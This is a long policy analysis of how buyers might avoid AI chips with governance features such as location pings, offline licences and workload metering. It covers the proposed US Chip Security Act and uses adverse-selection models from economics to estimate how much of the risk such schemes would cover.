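# Adverse selection of buyers away from AI chips with governance features

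## Governance features on AI chips and the buyers who might avoid them

AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that data centres use to train and run AI models. The United States restricts their sale to China and some other countries, but smugglers get some of them there anyway. Lawmakers and researchers have therefore proposed adding governance features to the chips. A governance feature is a function in a chip, its firmware or its software that lets an outside party verify, limit or record the chip's use. A chip is governed if such a feature is switched on and ungoverned otherwise.

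Suppose a data-centre operator in Malaysia can choose between two chips of about the same speed, only one of which reports its location. An operator who plans to keep the chips in Malaysia gives up a little privacy by buying the reporting chip, but one who plans to send them on to Shenzhen could lose the whole deal, and will pay much more for the chip that doesn't report. If many buyers choose this way, the reporting chips will end up in data centres that weren't a concern in the first place. Economists call this adverse selection, where the people a scheme most needs to cover are the most likely to stay out of it. How far this would happen with AI chips depends on what the feature does, which buyers dislike it and how much, and what alternatives they have.

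### Three features, at different stages

Location verification means checking where a chip is, usually by timing how long it takes to answer a signed message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly can't be far from the server.

With offline licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid signed licence. The licence can reach the chip without a network connection, so the owner can keep the machines offline.

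Workload metering records how much computation a chip does, and possibly what kind, so that an outside party can check. A regulator could use the record to see whether a cluster had done a training run above an agreed size.

Location verification is the only governance feature in commercial use. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. It now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The timed check from an outside server, usually called a ping, is still a prototype. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) describes a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips using servers rented from Google. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for a tracking law, also points to working H100 prototypes.

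In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, says Nvidia's staff told him in private that of course they could track its chips, though they never put it in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which cites an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, which matters less now that the company is making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some overseas cloud providers. Using a check on 100,000 chips held by cooperative customers does not show whether it would also work on an owner who is trying to fool it.

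Licensing is still a proposal. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he wanted a law with two parts, one to track chips and one to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The bill he later co-sponsored covers only tracking. Infobae reports that he now plans a separate bill for 2027 requiring each advanced chip to verify its licence before going online. Workload metering is further off. Operators already collect much of the raw data by monitoring the temperature, power draw and performance of their own chips, but there is no trusted way to give an outsider a record that the operator cannot edit.

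### Two groups with reasons to avoid them

An evasion-minded buyer avoids a feature because it would expose or stop a forbidden use. An example is a front company that orders chips for Malaysia but has already sold them to someone in China. A developer that wanted to hide a training run from a regulator would also be evasion-minded, though location verification would not expose the run if the developer's data centre were in a permitted country.

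A reluctant legitimate buyer has lawful uses for the chips but avoids the feature because of concerns about secrecy, sovereignty or reliability. A foreign ministry might not want an American company to know where its computers are, and a bank might fear that a faulty check would shut its machines down. Buyers may also worry about things the feature doesn't do. When the tracking bill appeared in 2025, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches (remote shut-off functions) or back doors. Transformer points out that a timed location check needs neither, but Nvidia treated complaints about tracking and about kill switches or back doors as one problem, a loss of trust among overseas customers.

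Nobody has yet shown how many buyers would avoid AI chips with governance features. Industry executives predict that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals of every kind, and trade groups add that Chinese competitors would take the business, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. These forecasts come from companies that would bear the cost of the rule, and none includes a list of lost orders.

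A change in the law can also move a buyer from one group to the other. Until November 2026, an operator in Southeast Asia could buy American chips and rent most of them to a Chinese AI company without a licence to do so. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November, that requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China. An operator that disliked tracking in October because its customers valued discretion may dislike it in December because serving those customers can now be an offence.

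### Four ways to avoid a feature

The simplest way to avoid governance features is to use older chips. A chip sold before a feature existed, or before anyone switched it on, keeps working without it for as long as the hardware lasts. Some of these chips could gain features later. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already hold the cryptographic key that location checks need, so they would need only a firmware update. But the owner has to install the update, and an owner who wants to stay hidden has a strong reason not to.

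Buyers can also turn to chipmakers that the rules don't cover, above all Huawei. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes the tracking bill, puts Huawei's shipments in China at 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He compares this with what happened after Congress, with his vote, put commercial communications satellites under the munitions export rules (ITAR) in 1998. Foreign manufacturers built supply chains without American parts and advertised "ITAR-free" satellites.

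The satellite case shows that an export rule can create a market for products it does not cover. It is weaker evidence about a tracking feature, because the 1998 rule put every sale through arms licensing, a far heavier burden than a location check. The Huawei figures are even weaker evidence, because they cover sales inside China, where Nvidia's data-centre revenue is close to zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Most Chinese customers who bought Huawei chips in 2026 were not choosing between a tracked American chip and an untracked Chinese one. Huawei's sales in countries where Nvidia can sell freely would be a better test.

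The grey market is the trade in genuine chips outside the channels that the maker or the law allows. Erich Grunewald, who studies smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia usually imports the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that diversion happened, but on 1 December 2026 he conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had reached China this way, according to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* in The Business Times.

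Last, a company can rent chips in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet, as some Chinese firms do in Southeast Asia. Renting defeats location verification without any tampering, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be and pass every location check. Of the three features, only workload metering is aimed at what a tenant does with the chip.

### The Chip Security Act

The main live proposal for a compulsory feature is the US Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others took up in the House. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), dated 28 June 2026, sets out a detailed version as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The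 mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to any other country that Commerce names. The requirement would cover only products designed or marketed for data centres, and would exempt ordinary central processors, network switches and all chips inside the United States.

"Mechanism" is a broad word here, and the bill accepts four kinds:

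- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic certifications that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, provided it keeps continuous control of the chips;
- ping-based location checks through a trusted server, run in software or firmware;
- anything else, alone or in combination, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

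Commerce chooses among these options and may choose differently by region and by buyer. An American cloud company with a data centre in Japan might only have to sign a certificate, while a little-known operator in Malaysia might have to answer pings. This flexibility matters for adverse selection because it lets the government place the lightest burden on the buyers who worry it least, so that fewer of them have a reason to leave, and keep the check that is hardest to cheat for the rest. MIT Technology Review judges pings the hardest of the options to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, found them the cheapest, Infobae reports.

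Audits look weaker. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal background, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could hide or fix violations before the inspector arrives. This seems right for any operator who knows the date, but the Act's text leaves Commerce free to require surprise inspections, which would resolve most of the problem.

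Under the June text, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a function that stops a chip outside a set area). The section also does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It does not ban kill switches, and Commerce keeps whatever other powers it already has. In practice, the bill would create a duty to verify where chips are but no means of turning them off, and it does not address licensing or metering.

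The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law. Commerce would report to Congress on the available mechanisms within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days, and issue the final rule and the requirement within one year. If the Act passed in December 2026, chips might leave the factory without any mechanism until December 2027. An assessment of stronger mechanisms would follow within two years of enactment, and Commerce could then take two more years to require them, if it decided to. Rehman notes that the May 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement.

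The reporting requirement has also become weaker. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 required Commerce to make companies report any chip whose location they could not confirm. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" that requirement. A buyer intent on evasion has less to fear from a missed location check if nobody has to report it.

The Chip Security Act's route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes nearly every year. By mid-November the Senate's version of the bill contained the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill amid* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. A scandal over Huang's ties to an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore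 company under investigation for smuggling, then brought new support. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that lawmakers were circulating revised language and that both the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, favoured including chip restrictions.

Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December. No final text was public then. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* quotes the head of The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%. The June wording is therefore a good guide to the design, but the details may change.

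### What a mandate changes

While a governance feature is voluntary, a buyer can easily avoid it by ordering the same chip from the same maker and leaving the feature switched off, with no loss of speed and no new software to learn. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence for some overseas cloud providers removes that option for them, but they can still buy from its American rival AMD. A legal mandate on exports covers both companies, so a foreign buyer who wants a chip without the feature has only worse options: using older hardware, switching to another maker's software, paying a smuggler's price, or renting chips instead of owning them.

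The Act does not fully close any of these ways to avoid governed chips. The June text covers a chip already in a foreign data centre only when it is transferred or moved. It does not cover renting, which is why Commerce and Congress have targeted that with separate rules. The grey market is the Act's main target, but a smuggled chip with a location check would still run at full speed in Shenzhen. It would only fail to respond to the check, and the company that had vouched for it would face the consequences. Chips inside the United States are exempt, so a smuggler could also buy directly from a large supply of chips that are not required to have the mechanism.

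To address foreign competition, the bill requires Commerce to assess the competitiveness of foreign chips every year and lets it waive the whole mechanism requirement. To grant a waiver, Commerce must find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are contrary to national security, and that its other export powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. Commerce may also recommend looser export limits for chips that carry a mechanism. This could make the governed chip more attractive to a lawful buyer in a country where licences are hard to get, but it would not help a buyer whose plans no licence would allow.

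## How buyers sort themselves between governed and ungoverned chips

Under the Chip Security Act, foreign buyers would still have several ways to avoid governed chips, all of them costly. Since 1970, economists have studied who bears such costs, mostly in the markets for used cars and insurance. Their work explains why the riskiest buyers might be the first to abandon governed chips, although the chip market lacks the price spiral that can destroy an insurance market.

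### Used cars and insurance

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) described a used-car market in which the owner of a car knows whether it is a lemon (a bad car) and the buyer doesn't. Good cars and lemons therefore have to sell at the same price, and owners of good cars keep them if that price is too low.

Autor's lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (2004) give a numerical example. Buyers value a good car at $2,000 and a lemon at $1,000, while owners would accept $1,600 and $800. If half the cars are lemons, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $1,500. No owner of a good car will sell for that, so only lemons are sold, even though every good car is worth $400 more to a buyer than to its owner. If 40% are lemons, buyers will pay $1,600, just enough to keep the good cars on the market. Akerlof showed that with many grades of quality,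 the better grades can drop out one after another until nobody trades.

In insurance, the buyer knows more than the seller. Akerlof argued that as the premium rises, the people who still buy are increasingly those who are sure they will need to claim, which raises the insurer's costs again. Einav and Finkelstein describe in *Selection in Insurance Markets* (2011) how this becomes a "death spiral" when an insurer sets each year's premium to match the previous year's average cost. They cite a health plan for Harvard University employees as a real case.

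Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, asked what happens when insurers can offer different amounts of cover. Suppose everyone buys the same policy at a price based on the average risk. A rival can offer a little less cover for a lower premium, and low-risk people will switch because they seldom expect to claim. The original policy then loses money because only high-risk people still buy it. If the market reaches an equilibrium at all, high-risk people buy full cover at a high price and low-risk people buy partial cover at a low one, so insurers can infer from each buyer's choice a risk they could not observe directly.

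In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model of insurance, customers can reveal their risk of an accident by the policy they choose. A buyer's choice between a governed and an ungoverned chip could also reveal something about the buyer, but it is harder to interpret. Rothschild and Stiglitz assumed that people were identical except for their risk of an accident, while chip buyers also differ in how much they value secrecy and how badly a shutdown would hurt them.

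### Why chips need not have a price spiral

In most markets, as Einav and Finkelstein explain, demand depends on what buyers want and cost depends on how the product is made. In insurance, a customer's hidden risk affects both. Chips are like most products, since Nvidia spends the same amount making a chip for a hospital as for a smuggler. It therefore has no reason to raise the price of governed chips when smugglers stop buying them. If Nvidia had to pay penalties for diverted chips, its costs would depend partly on who bought them, but they would fall when the smugglers left.

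The regulator bears the loss when risky buyers switch to ungoverned chips. A location check costs about the same on every chip, but nearly all its benefit comes from the few chips that someone would otherwise misuse.

Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary Regulation*, studied a government scheme with a similar problem. In 2016 Medicare, the US public health insurer for elderly and disabled people, began a trial in 67 metropolitan areas. It paid hospitals one sum for each hip or knee replacement and the care that followed, instead of a separate fee for each service. After two years Medicare made the scheme voluntary for half of the hospitals, and about three-quarters of that half dropped out.

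The hospitals that stayed tended to have low bills already, so they could collect more money without changing anything. In the study's terms, this is selection on levels. There was also some selection on slopes, meaning hospitals that had cut their bills more under the scheme were more likely to stay. This effect was good for Medicare but small.

With chips, both effects would probably hurt the regulator. Operators would accept a location check most readily if it didn't change their behaviour. Selection on slopes would run in the opposite direction from the hospital case, because a hospital that cut its bills could keep some of the savings, while a smuggler who stopped smuggling because of a location check would only lose income.

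### A model with three kinds of buyer

A simple model shows how this sorting might work. Let a buyer's aversion cost, *a*, be what a governance feature costs that buyer, as a share of the chip's price:

*a = c + d + qL*

Here *c* is the buyer's loss from giving up secrecy, and *d* is the expected loss from the feature wrongly disabling a chip. The chance that the feature detects a forbidden use by the buyer is *q*, and *L* is the buyer's loss if it does. For a buyer with no forbidden use, *qL* is zero.

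The cost of leaving, *g*, is what a buyer loses by using an ungoverned alternative, through a higher price, weaker performance, worse software or legal risk. Like *a*, it is measured as a share of the chip's price. A buyer leaves when *a* is greater than *g*.

Suppose a bank values the loss of secrecy at 10% of the chip's price. It also estimates a 0.5% chance of a wrongful shutdown that would cost it ten times the chip's price, which adds 5%. Its aversion cost is therefore 15%. A front company may not care about secrecy or wrongful shutdowns, but if it has a 30% chance of losing twice the chip's price, its aversion cost is 60%.

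The table shows an invented market with 100 units of demand. Risk per unit is the chance that a buyer uses a unit for something dangerous, and multiplying it by the number of units gives the expected number of dangerous uses.

| Buyers | Units of demand | Aversion cost | Risk per unit | Expected dangerous uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 90 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| Reluctant legitimate | 8 | 15% | 0.1% | 0.008 |
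| Evasion-minded | 2 | 60% | 20% | 0.4 |

The two evasion-minded units account for about 80% of the total of 0.498 expected dangerous uses. The scheme's success then depends on both coverage of compute, which is the share of all computing power on governed chips, and coverage of risk, which is the share of expected dangerous use on those chips.

If the cost of leaving is 70%, nobody leaves, and the scheme covers 100% of both compute and risk. If the cost is 30%, the two evasion-minded units leave. The scheme still covers 98% of compute, but it covers only 0.098 of the 0.498 total risk, or about 20%. A regulator who counted only chips would therefore greatly overestimate how well the scheme was working.

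When the cost of leaving is 10%, the eight reluctant legitimate units leave too. Coverage of compute falls to 90% and coverage of risk to about 18%. Losing these buyers hardly affects coverage of risk, because they were never dangerous, but it makes dangerous uses much harder to find. The ungoverned pool now has ten units instead of two, and its risk per unit has fallen from 20% to about 4%. An inspector who chose ungoverned units at random would have to check about 25 to expect to find one dangerous use, compared with five before.

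Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, describes a similar split in the debate over AI models that anyone can download. He argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push demand of all kinds into unmonitored channels. A supervised alternative would keep more of that demand in view, but people who specifically want to evade oversight would still leave. His argument is about policy, and he does not measure how many people leave. He also quotes a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, who expect evasion especially where rules severely affect either access to chips or privacy. Privacy matters to both groups of leavers in the model, so a regulator could not use even this prediction to tell which kind of buyer had gone.

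### When the buyers who leave are the safe ones

Sometimes lower-risk people are more likely to buy insurance, which is the opposite of adverse selection. Economists call this advantageous selection, and Einav and Finkelstein trace the idea to a 1990 paper by Hemenway. In the American market for long-term care insurance, for example, cautious people are more likely to buy cover and less likely to need a nursing home. Their caution affects their decision to buy more than their risk does, so the insurer's customers are safer than average.

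For chips, the pattern is advantageous for the regulator if the buyers who most dislike a feature are safer than average. Suppose the evasion-minded buyers in the example are confident that they can fool the location check, so the check costs them only 1% of the chip's price. If leaving costs 10%, only the reluctant legitimate buyers now leave. Coverage of compute is 92% and coverage of risk is about 98%. These figures would look like a great success even though the dangerous buyers have stayed only because they don't expect the check to catch them.

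Selection tends to be adverse when aversion and risk are positively correlated across units of demand, and advantageous when they are negatively correlated. The correlation is about 0.91 in the original example and slightly below zero in this variant. Researchers can seldom observe how averse each buyer is, so insurance researchers instead compare the average cost of people with more cover and people with less. Einav and Finkelstein report that some markets show adverse selection, some show advantageous selection, and some show no difference.

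A comparison of governed and ungoverned chips would run into the same difficulties as the insurance studies:

- Being unmonitored may itself change how people behave. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied an American car insurer that offered to monitor its customers' driving. Safer drivers were likelier to accept, and those who did became 30% safer while the insurer monitored them. A simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored drivers would mix these two effects together.
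- The buyers must have had the same options at the same prices. A company in China that runs ungoverned chips because it can't legally buy governed ones hasn't shown any aversion to the feature.
- The researcher has to observe risk in both groups. An insurer doesn't see claims from people it doesn't insure, and a regulator may know very little about what happens on ungoverned chips.

### What a refusal tells the regulator

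A regulator may be able to learn something from the refusal itself. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analysed a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't lie about them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something, and telling the truth costs nothing, the buyer's best response is to assume that whatever the salesman hides is very bad, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman then does best by revealing everything. Sanford Grossman had given essentially the same argument a year earlier.

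Autor illustrates this with paintings. Sellers know what their paintings are worth to them, and buyers will pay 50% more than that. A painting of average quality would sell for $75,000, but buyers can't judge quality without an appraisal. Suppose appraisals are free and the sellers of the best paintings get them. Buyers then expect the unappraised paintings to be worse and will pay only $56,250 for one. That gives the sellers of the next-best paintings a reason to get appraisals too, which lowers the price of the rest again. This continues until every seller has an appraisal, except perhaps the one whose painting is worthless.

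A regulator can judge chip buyers by whether they accept a location check. Operators with nothing to hide accept, which makes the regulator more suspicious of those who refuse. The more innocent refusers then accept to avoid suspicion. If this continued until no one else switched, only the worst buyers would still refuse, and the regulator would know whom to inspect.

The argument is weaker if people lose something by revealing the truth. In Autor's example, sellers of paintings worth less than $10,000 don't get an appraisal because it costs $5,000. For a legitimate chip buyer, the equivalent of the fee is *c + d*, the harm from lost secrecy and possible wrongful shutdown. A bank whose machines are where it promised may still refuse a location check to keep their location secret.

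Honest refusals also protect dishonest buyers. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives an example of a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller who knows the product is bad can stay silent. Buyers can't tell that seller from an honest one with nothing to report, so they think better of the bad product than it deserves.

In the invented market, a refusal is weaker evidence that a buyer is evasion-minded when the cost of leaving is lower. Evasion-minded buyers account for 2% of units. At a cost of leaving of 30%, only they refuse, so a refusal identifies them with certainty. At 10%, two of the ten units that leave are theirs, so a refusal raises the chance from 2% to 20%. That tenfold increase is a reason to look more closely, but a regulator who treated every refusal as proof of guilt in this case would be wrong four times out of five.

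The regulator could also make refusal more expensive, for example by auditing everyone who refuses. If the audits cost refusers 6% of the chip's price, the cost of leaving rises from 10% to 16%. The reluctant legitimate buyers, whose aversion cost is 15%, now accept the feature, and only the evasion-minded still refuse. To get them to accept it too, the regulator would have to raise the cost of leaving to 60%. Exposing the evasion-minded buyers is therefore much cheaper than getting them to accept the feature, provided that the regulator can see who has refused. This might work for a data centre that buys ungoverned chips openly, but not for one that buys them on the grey market under another company's name.

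Jin and Vasserman found that obstacles to joining a car insurer's monitoring programme were so large that the insurer had to offer big discounts to get drivers to join. Many safe drivers still stayed out, so refusing to be monitored was only weak evidence of bad driving. This suggests that a chip buyer's refusal of governance features can also remain hard to interpret for a long time. Chip buyers are companies with lawyers and engineers, so they may weigh a governance feature more carefully than a driver weighs an insurance offer, but they also have more secrets to protect.

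### Which assumptions matter

The low coverage of risk in the example depends mostly on the assumption that an evasion-minded unit is 200 times as dangerous as any other. If its risk were 2% instead of 20%, coverage of risk at a 30% cost of leaving would be about 71%. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI chips. Aversion costs and the cost of leaving might be easier to estimate. In farming, prices for old tractors have made such estimates possible.

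The example also assumes that every buyer would lose the same amount by leaving governed chips. A company that already breaks export law may lose little more by using the grey market, while a bank would risk its reputation and its licence. If so, the bank is more likely to stay than the example suggests. Governed chips would still cover little of the risk, but refusing them would be stronger evidence that a buyer poses a risk.

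Coverage of risk is also different from catching evaders. Suppose the cost of leaving is 30% of the chip's price, and an evasion-minded buyer cares only about getting caught, which would cost twice that price. The buyer stays as long as the chance of getting caught is no higher than 15%, because *qL* is then at most 30%. If the regulator improves the check beyond that point, the buyer leaves, but the better check still forces the buyer to pay 30% more or use a worse chip. Some buyers would give up the plan altogether, but the model leaves them out because it assumes that every buyer ends up with one kind of chip or the other.

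Einav and Finkelstein discuss compulsory insurance as the standard remedy for adverse selection, but show that it can do more harm than good if insurance is expensive to run, because it forces cover on people for whom it costs more than it is worth. A chip mandate has a similar drawback. In the example, if all 98 legitimate units stay, the feature costs their owners a total of three times the price of one unit, of which ordinary buyers pay 1.8 and reluctant buyers 1.2. They pay this whether the mandate covers 100% or 20% of the risk, so a mandate that is easy to avoid provides much less protection for the same money.

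Finally, the example assumes that the cost of leaving stays the same however many buyers leave, but it may rise or fall depending on the supply of ungoverned chips. Suppose the cost would be 10%, but only two ungoverned units exist. Buyers of ten units want to leave, so they bid up the price, and the evasion-minded buyers win because they will pay the most. Coverage of risk is again about 20%, and the seller of the ungoverned chips collects the extra money. If only one ungoverned unit exists, the other unit of evasion-minded demand has to be met with a governed chip, and coverage of risk rises to about 60%. A limit on ungoverned supply therefore raises coverage of risk only when it is tight enough to leave some evasion-minded buyers without an ungoverned chip.

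If ungoverned supply grows with demand, leaving can become cheaper as more buyers do it, because a rival chipmaker with more customers can spread its design costs over more chips and spend more on software. Suppose the cost of leaving starts at 16% and falls by one percentage point for every unit that leaves. At first only the evasion-minded buyers, who account for two units, leave. That lowers the cost to 14%, and the reluctant legitimate buyers follow. With ten units gone, the cost is 6%, and the ordinary buyers stay. If the cost fell by 1.5 points per unit instead, it would be 1% after ten units had left, and the ordinary buyers would leave too, reducing coverage of both compute and risk to zero.

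Adverse selection away from governed chips spirals as it does in insurance, but because ungoverned chips get better or cheaper, not because governed chips get more expensive. Buyers who want to evade governance are too few to support a chip industry by themselves, so a rival chipmaker would need many legitimate customers. Most of those would probably come for reasons unrelated to governance features, such as price or a government's preference for domestic suppliers.

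## What location checks, offline licences and workload metering cost a buyer

The invented market had one unspecified governance feature, but the features that lawmakers and researchers have proposed would burden buyers in very different ways. A location check reveals roughly where a buyer's machines are, while an offline licence lets somebody else stop them. The burden depends on what an outsider learns, what power the outsider gains over the chip, and what happens when the feature malfunctions. Buyers weigh these factors differently, so they don't all object most to the same feature.

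### Location checks

In a location check, a landmark server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back, and the signature proves which chip answered.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), explains how to turn the response time into a distance. A signal in fibre-optic cable covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

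*D = 200 × t / 2*

A reply with a round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. The true distance is usually shorter, because internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km, though the cities are about 7,500 km apart. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a regulator can narrow down the area by using several landmark servers.

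A chip can prove that it is near a server by answering quickly, but a slow network can make a nearby chip look far away. This causes false alarms, especially near borders. Seoul is about 600 km from the Chinese city of Qingdao, so a server in Seoul can rule out Qingdao only if the chip answers within 6 milliseconds. IAPS also considers a stricter calculation, which lowers the limit to 4 milliseconds by using the speed of light in a vacuum, the fastest any signal can travel. After trying this calculation on real response times, IAPS thought that chips might fail to prove they were nearby in more than half of cases. More servers and better calibration would reduce the problem, but an honest operator far from any landmark server would still have more trouble than one close by.

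Timing methods give an outsider only a rough location, to within about 10 to 1,000 km. GPS can be accurate to 3 metres but is easy to fake and unreliable inside a data centre. The imprecision of timing methods helps the buyer, because a regulator can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia without learning which building it is in. Many checks together reveal more, and IAPS points out that a regulator could notice a large cluster of chips in one region, or suspect that a chip had moved if its response time suddenly changed.

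A timed location check that only pings the chip protects privacy because it needs no other data, as the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues. Other location tools can collect much more. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's server, continuously gathers basic operating data about the GPUs and the server, and sends it to a cloud platform that Nvidia manages. The Center for AI Safety notes that chips already transmit a lot of data about temperature and power use. Answering a ping therefore adds little to what a buyer discloses, unless the buyer currently keeps that data in the building.

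A location check gives the outsider no direct power over the chip. If the check malfunctions, the operator may have to answer questions or receive an inspector, but the machines keep running. IAPS mentions "region locking" as a possible addition that would disable a chip, or slow its connections to other chips, if nobody could verify its location. A slow network could then shut down an honest buyer's machines, and the feature would burden the buyer about as much as an offline licence.

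Some operators may want to know where their own chips are. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses a similar method to protect its in-house AI chips against theft. But Alphabet keeps the results to itself, so its example doesn't show that owners would be happy to share location data.

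Lawful buyers with secret sites would mind location checks more than other lawful buyers. Among buyers intent on evasion, smugglers would mind them most, unless they expected to fool the check. IAPS warns that capable adversaries could do so, as do Avellar and Grunewald (2026) in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Avellar and Grunewald add that the check works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it can't detect a diversion during shipping.

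If the law requires some kind of check, a buyer has to compare pings with the alternatives. Avellar and Grunewald rate pings as "not invasive" and on-site inspections as "invasive", so a buyer who refused pings to protect its privacy could end up with a more invasive check. They also discuss a scheme where the US government picks chips at random and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send each one to a nearby American embassy or similar office. They think this would cause little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one fleet of 1,056 GPUs, staff replaced about 0.45% a year.

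### What location checks cost to build

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is higher, at up to $1 million for the firmware and another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. If the servers cost $12.5 million a year and checked only the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence already covers, they would cost $125 per chip per year, or about 0.4% of the price of a $30,000 chip. That share would fall as the system covered more chips.

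The Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September 2026 that location pings are the cheapest option in the Chip Security Act, Infobae reported. The Act's other options are mainly inspections and company declarations, so the finding doesn't show how the cost of pings compares with that of licensing or metering.

The chipmaker or the government would pay most of these costs at first. Nvidia doesn't charge customers for Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Even if Nvidia passed on the full cost of a ping system, few buyers would give up a better chip to save 0.4%. Buyers care much more about secrecy and the risk of a shutdown.

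### Offline licences

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version of offline licensing that a chipmaker could deliver through an update to the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. The regulator issues a small file for each chip. The file names the chip, has its own licence number, and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs it with a secret key. The chip then goes through four steps:

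1. When it starts, it looks for an unused licence. It checks the signature, the chip's identity and the allowance, and makes sure that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
2. It permanently records the number, so that the owner can't use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
4. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

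Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. Owners could load several licences in advance and automate most of the work. For an air-gapped site, which has no connection to outside networks, the owner could email the chips' identity numbers to the regulator and carry the licences in.

Petrie thinks a chip might have enough secure memory to record only tens or hundreds of licences in its lifetime. If it had room for 100, one-week licences would run out in less than two years. Longer licences would be more convenient for the owner, but a smuggled chip would then keep working for longer after the regulator stopped renewing its licence.

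The regulator learns which chips an owner has and, from licence renewals, roughly how much they run. It could also use the licence application to ask about the owner, the purpose and the location, but it would have to trust the owner's answer about location, whereas a ping measures it.

Licensing gives the regulator far more power than a location check does, because the regulator can stop a chip by not renewing its licence. Petrie mentions that the regulator could withhold licences for chips that an inspection found to be missing, or delay licences more broadly if somebody developed an AI system with very dangerous capabilities. A hospital that had followed every rule might accept the first power but object strongly to the second, because the regulator could shut down its machines over something another company had done.

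Foreign buyers would also care about who holds the key that signs licences. Petrie argues that chipmakers probably shouldn't decide on licences, because they have a conflict of interest. To protect against a stolen key, he suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from two-thirds of an approved group. The two-thirds rule might also reassure a foreign buyer, since no single government in a group of three could stop the buyer's chips by refusing to sign, as it could if every regulator had to sign.

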